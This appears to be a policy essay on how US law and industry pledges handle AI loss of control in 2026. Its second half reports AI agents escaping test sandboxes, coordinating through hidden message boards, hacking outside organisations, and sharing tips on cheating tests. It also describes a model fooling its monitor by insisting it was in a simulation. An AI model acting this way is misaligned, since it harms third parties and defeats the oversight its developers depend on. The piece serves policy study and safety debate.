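On September 29, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies, Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order the same day to replace the term "AI".

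Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points centred on internal controls and outside audits. The companies promised to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, where alignment means how well a model follows its developer's intentions. They would give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside assessors would evaluate the companies under broadly worded requirements, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal progress reports on the controls.

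No federal body licenses such assessors, so each company presumably chooses its own. The White House announced no way to enforce the promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen.

He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who misuse the models. But he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers and would be a more natural agency to act on a broken promise. California might do more, because it could sue a company for breaking promises included in the safety framework the company publishes under SB 53. But the law doesn't require companies to include these promises in their frameworks.

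### A qualified welcome, and the case against

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute's Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His support fits the optimists' usual preferences, since the companies accepted audits without a new agency or a legal duty. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also said the commitment was a start and that the companies would do more.

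Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. In his view, the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions, and the public bears the consequences.

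A joint promise could ease that race a little, because each company may be willing to spend more time on safety if it expects its rivals to do the same. But each company's progress reports go to its own board, so without publication or a shared auditor, a company that kept its promise could not tell whether it was falling behind a rival that broke its own.

The board committee also depends on what staff tell it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before one of the summer's attacks. A committee with independent directors might have acted on those concerns, but only if somebody had passed them on. Whistleblower protections would make staff more likely to do so, but Congress still had not passed any.

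### Does too little law lead to improvised control?

These events gave Ball and others a practical argument for modest regulation. They argued that if Congress wrote no rules, frightened officials would use whatever powers they had, and the result might be harsher and less predictable than a law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have only private, one-off directives to use. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. Ball compared AI developers to the cryptocurrency industry, where even most of the hardcore libertarians came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration used its existing powers against them.

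The June order fits this argument. Officials who feared one jailbreak used an export law, kept their reasons secret, and in effect cut off Americans too. GPT-5.6 is an even clearer example if Ball's account is right, because the government restricted it with a request and no formal order. Ball defended reactive government as democratic when he spoke to Wiblin in 2025, but the June order showed how badly an unprepared government can react.

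Light-touch rules already existed, but they did not prevent the order. California's disclosure law had been in force for more than five months, Anthropic had published its safety framework, and the federal government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. None of this gave Commerce an agreed way to decide whether the jailbreak was serious, and Ball's October bill would not have either.

His June plan might have helped more. A licensed cybersecurity auditor could have tried the same jailbreak on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and reported within days whether Fable 5 was more dangerous. Officials could still have ignored the report unless a statute limited when they could stop a model, as the FRONTIER Act later proposed to do.

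The argument also supports clear rules more than light ones. Under a licensing law with a published safety test, Anthropic would have known before the launch what it had to do, which would have removed much of the uncertainty Ball complained about. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Optimists still need their other arguments, about cost and how little anyone knows, to show that the rules should also be light.

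The June order may also have been politically motivated. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export restriction as proof that he had been right to expel the company. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, they might have found a way under a better law too, but they would have had to give reasons that a court could check. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that a grudge against Anthropic was not the only reason for the order.

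The September pledge is harder to fit into the argument. In June, the government shut off a model over a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, had not led to any harm. In September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, it accepted a voluntary pledge. So the lack of a law did not reliably produce heavy control. It let officials be severe in one month and lenient in another, and companies could not predict which to expect.

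The September pledge did little to change this. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, called consensus in Congress "elusive". On October 4, the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The task force may help agencies agree on how to respond to the next dangerous model, but only Congress can give them new legal powers to act.

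## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026: how each measure handles loss of control

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations. The incidents were modest cases of loss of control. Most light-touch measures deal with people who misuse a model or products already on sale. These incidents involved no criminal user, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the largest attack.

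### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before it became public, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep agents off the internet and, in many cases, away from each other. On May 12, one agent left a note for others on an internal server that stored software packages. Agents began using the server as a message board, and by May 26 they were also using it to reach the internet.

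OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know the message board existed. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to agents moving through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted its hacking tests. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

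The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Problems from that unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On July 9, one took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. On July 11, agents broke into Hugging Face, partly with credentials that its users had left exposed online, and within a day they had spread across several of its server clusters. None of the agents on the message board alerted a human. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, there were about 1,200 of them, and some 700 joined the attack.

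Hugging Face detected the break-in, shut it down and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21, eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet.

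### A German wiki and US government websites

OpenAI did not disclose everything itself. In early September, Reuters linked the company's agents to the May hijacking of a German wiki, as Mission Local noted. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki as another message board, where they shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests.

On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. Nine days later, it disclosed that an internal review had found agents using two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). OpenAI said the agents had read only public information and had not broken into anything.

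Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, had been investigating separately, using data from the open web. It said that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website and failed. It also found rogue activity aimed at other federal agencies and several state governments, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four cases

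OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs and had turned up three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and contacted the three affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

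Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. The original search had missed it, and staff found it while collecting records for the model-testing group METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What it did | Noticed by Anthropic | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task | August | September |
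| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | July 24 | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | July 24 | July 30 |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real | July 24 | July 30 |

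### A faulty test or a faulty model?

If a test is misconfigured, such as by leaving an internet connection open, a network engineer can fix it in an afternoon. But a misaligned model may need retraining, and it may misbehave elsewhere in the meantime.

All four of Anthropic's cases began with a misconfiguration. An outside company had built the tests, which had live internet access because of a misunderstanding, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they did not. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because Claude seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise.

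By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. The research model had looked better because it stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 was easier to correct, and it attacked much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

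The Hugging Face attack is a clearer case of misalignment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. People made mistakes too. In an August 4 letter from the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), state attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its environment was really isolated. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products.

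Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Misconfiguration cannot explain this incident, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the institute had not told its models to avoid the internet, and that its researchers were not sure when the agent understood that it was taking real actions.

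The developers had told every one of these models to hack something. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argued that none of the hacks would have happened without prompting, and that it was unclear whether models were really escaping on their own. But when Anthropic later simulated ordinary coding jobs that a model could not finish inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of them without being told to hack.

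### Is there a user to punish?

The Hugging Face attack is the best incident for testing the measures because it has the fullest public record and the agents involved did the most to get around their restrictions.

A rule on how AI is used, the kind Thierer prefers, works only if there is a person to punish, because prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent. Federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into a company's servers, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Texas act also depends on intent.

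OpenAI was both the developer and the user. A legislature could treat a hacking test as a use of AI and require, for example, that the tester check that the sandbox has no route to the internet. Such a rule would formally fit Thierer's distinction between uses and development, but in practice it would regulate how a frontier lab develops its models, because labs run these tests to decide what safeguards a new model needs.

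### Did anyone have to tell the government?

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report either, because they define a critical safety incident in the same words (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

Arnold and Llerena also identify a circular problem in these laws. A company has to report deception only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but officials often can't judge that risk without the details a report would give them. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI would not have had to explain how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long the company took to notice. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that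 show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose a security failure, whether or not anyone was harmed.

SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal models would not necessarily cover the attack, even though the model responsible was for internal use only. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the act's duty as applying to "any assessment of catastrophic risk", so a company that has not assessed something has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess risks badly or not at all if a duty to report depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

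The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to file a report within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had lost control of a model. If the deadline ran from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public. If it ran from late May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet, officials would have had about six weeks' notice. But in May the company could easily have argued that it had not lost control and that a few agents had merely found a bug.

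### Could an employee have spoken safely?

If a member of the team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May had reported it to a government agency, she would have had little protection in California, like the engineer who found the broken monitor. OpenAI had apparently broken no law, and a few notes on a server were hardly evidence of a catastrophe.

Grassley's bill would have helped more as the weeks passed. By June 27, agents had administrator access to the server, and staff had looked at an alert and let the test continue. An employee could reasonably have called that a specific danger that the company had failed to respond to appropriately. Until the agents attacked someone, people could still have disputed whether the danger was "substantial."

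Whistleblower protection removes the fear of speaking up, but fear may not have been the main problem. It appears from OpenAI's account that the people who saw the first signs did not realise how serious they were and that the people who handled the July outage had not heard about them, and no statute would have connected the two teams.

### Would an auditor have looked at internal tests?

No scheme already in law would have sent an auditor to examine the tests. California's IVOs can assess only what a company hires them to assess, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. A certifier under Ball's 2025 proposal would have examined the whole company, but the standards it wrote for itself would have determined whether it looked at internal tests. Only the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers' verifiers examine models used solely inside the company.

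Timing would still have been a problem. Sixty days passed between the first note on the message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. A verifier that visited every six months could have missed that whole period between visits in April and October.

An auditor is better at finding a missing safeguard than at catching an attack in progress. Before the attack, OpenAI used AI systems to read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but it did not run these monitors on the hacking tests. An auditor could have found this gap in a day by comparing a list of the tests with a list of the monitored ones. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat flattering, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from its investigation.

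The review after the attack shows that what an auditor can examine depends on its legal rights. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate, but limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well its safeguards or its own investigation had worked. So the public got a detailed report on what the agents did but little independent evidence of what the company knew in May. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected to the company's reported restrictions on independent auditing.

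Anthropic gave METR better terms: at least eight weeks, access to records from outside the incident period, and staff who were free to share confidential information. But both companies set their own terms, whereas a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could demand unredacted records.

Outside testers can also cause the loss of control they are supposed to detect. An outside company built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and the British institute's incident happened during its own testing. To measure what a model can do, evaluators have to remove some of its safeguards, so a law that requires more testing will also give models more chances to escape. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside testers before they run an unreleased model with some safeguards removed.

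### Could anyone have ordered a halt?

OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test on June 27 and chose not to. No government official had a power designed for the situation. The Commerce Department's export order against Fable 5 that month restricted who could use a model, and that kind of restriction would not have stopped agents that were already running. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would require an imminent catastrophic risk, and the government would also have had to know about the agents.

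A government order would almost certainly have come too late. The agents found the exposed credentials on July 10 and had administrator-level access to several Hugging Face clusters by July 12. The FRONTIER Act allows more time for sending a report than the whole break-in took.

Since the attack, OpenAI has told staff who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on June 27 and the alert had counted as severe enough, staff would have had to pause the test, because the alert was true. Congress could require such a rule without giving any official the power to approve models, and an auditor could check the logs to see whether staff followed it.

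The outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend did better than the rules on developers. Hugging Face caught the intruders and shut them out by itself, and the library to which Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package automatically removed it in less than an hour. But Bailey (2026) reports in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that when Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, their safety filters blocked the requests because analysing an attack looks much like launching one. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

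### What a shield for misuse leaves out

Ball's proposed shield would not cover a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI whether or not OpenAI was certified. This is fair to the victim, but it means certification gives a developer no extra reward for preventing escapes.

If the hypothetical developer with $28 million a year in expected liability for misuse also faced $10 million a year for escapes, a certificate with a full shield would remove only the $28 million. The certificate would therefore be worth as much to a developer with insecure test environments as to one with secure ones.

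A certifier could refuse to certify a company until it fixed test environments that agents could escape, which would deny the company the liability shield for misuse in the meantime. But the extra inspections would cost money, and a rival certifier that skipped them could sell the same shield more cheaply. To prevent this, the commission that licenses certifiers would have to require all of them to check containment. Ball wanted to keep the commission from writing broad rules, but it could probably still require these checks by refusing licences to applicants whose audits left containment out.

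Without a reward from the certificate, the developer's incentive comes from ordinary liability, and the Hugging Face attack would make a promising negligence case. OpenAI ran agents with reduced safeguards and no monitoring of their reasoning, and it kept the tests going after several warnings. But the damages would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size, because Hugging Face lost some private data and had to clean up its servers. Courts award damages for actual harm, not for the much greater harm the agents might have caused if they had reached a hospital network. Courts can add punitive damages for reckless conduct, but the Supreme Court has indicated that these should seldom reach ten times the actual harm.

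An escape may do more damage than the developer is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of an escape that would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, because it can lose no more than it owns. If a better sandbox cost $100 million a year and removed the risk completely, it would prevent far more harm to the public than it cost, but the developer's shareholders would spend more on it than they could expect to save.

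A victim also has to know about an attack to sue over it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic told them after a search that no law required. A company more worried about lawsuits might have decided not to search, which is a good reason to combine liability with a duty to search for incidents and report them.

### Nobody can yet certify that a model is aligned

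No certifier can yet reliably test a model before anyone uses it and confirm that it will not try to escape, and neither can the companies that build the models. Anthropic audits every model for alignment before release, but those audits did not reveal that a model might misbehave this severely. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed clues suggesting a simulation with clues suggesting the real internet.

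After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to see whether its models would behave in the same way again.

| Share of simulated runs with | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severely harmful action, in a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| An attempt to get out of the sandbox, in ordinary coding work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| An attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

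A certifier that used only the third simulation would have passed Mythos 5, the model Anthropic found most troubling. One that used only the second would have given Mythos 5.1 a perfect score, although it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. The results depend so much on the scenario that a good score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations the certifier didn't think of.

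The scores could also be too pessimistic, because the AI system that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly warns that people easily misread results from staged tests. But a model that concludes harm is acceptable in a simulation is dangerous if it can't reliably tell whether it is in one. Anthropic also expects testing to get harder, because more capable models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

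Alignment tests gave Anthropic little help in deciding which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within normal variation, and employees found it more pleasant to use. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. An outside certifier with the same scores would have had no firm grounds to object to the release.

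Reading a model's reasoning is also insufficient on its own. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its attack, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

Certifiers could still usefully certify the precautions around a model instead of the model itself. An engineer can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, whether monitors cover every test, and how quickly staff respond to an alert. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Such precautions reduce the danger from misalignment even when no one can prove that a model is aligned, although agents that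 can find unknown flaws may sometimes get past them.

### Should the law cover how developers train models?

The attacks led some politicians to call for regulating how AI is developed. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wanted a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. He called reinforcement learning "the exact issue that caused the [OpenAI] incident". He did not, however, regret opposing SB 1047 in 2024.

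The evidence supports Khanna on the cause. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training rewarded this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards, and it attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did so. If the fault comes from training, a law that applies only from a model's release takes effect after the fault has developed.

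State Senator Scott Wiener said that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill's reporting rules covered a model's own unprompted behaviour. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented anything, because its ban on using an unreasonably risky model exempted testing. Nathan Calvin of Encode said only that the state could by now have been working on mandatory audits.

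More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for development to slow down, and in early September Wiener and other legislators made a similar call. Wiener did not support a complete pause, since anyone can already download capable open models, many of them from abroad. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic said it supported a coordinated and verifiable way to pace frontier development.

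The optimists can answer that the system worked tolerably well. Hugging Face contained the attack, nobody was hurt, the public found out, and the company responsible spent heavily to fix its security. Courts and auditors can deal with what remains. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, supports part of this view. It describes the Hugging Face breach as mostly a failure of containment, in which the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decided the outcome. Bailey, one of the more worried writers on this side, wanted government and industry to agree on standards for evaluating risks and disclosing incidents. He also wanted more capable American open models so that defenders would not have to rely on Chinese ones. Strict controls on development could make such American models scarcer.

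Calling the incidents "contained" is generous, since the agents were still gaining access inside OpenAI three days after Hugging Face, their victim, had announced the attack. The incidents came to light largely because Hugging Face published what it had found, Anthropic went looking, and journalists and Transluce found cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. If Hugging Face had been less open and Anthropic less curious, the public might never have learned of the incidents.

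The optimists have a better argument when they say a regulator would know less than the developer. Anthropic could not tell which of its training exercises were making Mythos 5 safer, and it dropped some useful ones because they seemed to make the model lazy. A federal agency writing detailed training rules that spring would have had less information and might have imposed the same mistake on the whole industry.

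This argument is much weaker against a duty to monitor. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Anthropic has installed monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. A law could require both without prescribing how developers train models, and it would also apply to developers that have not yet had an agent break out of a test.
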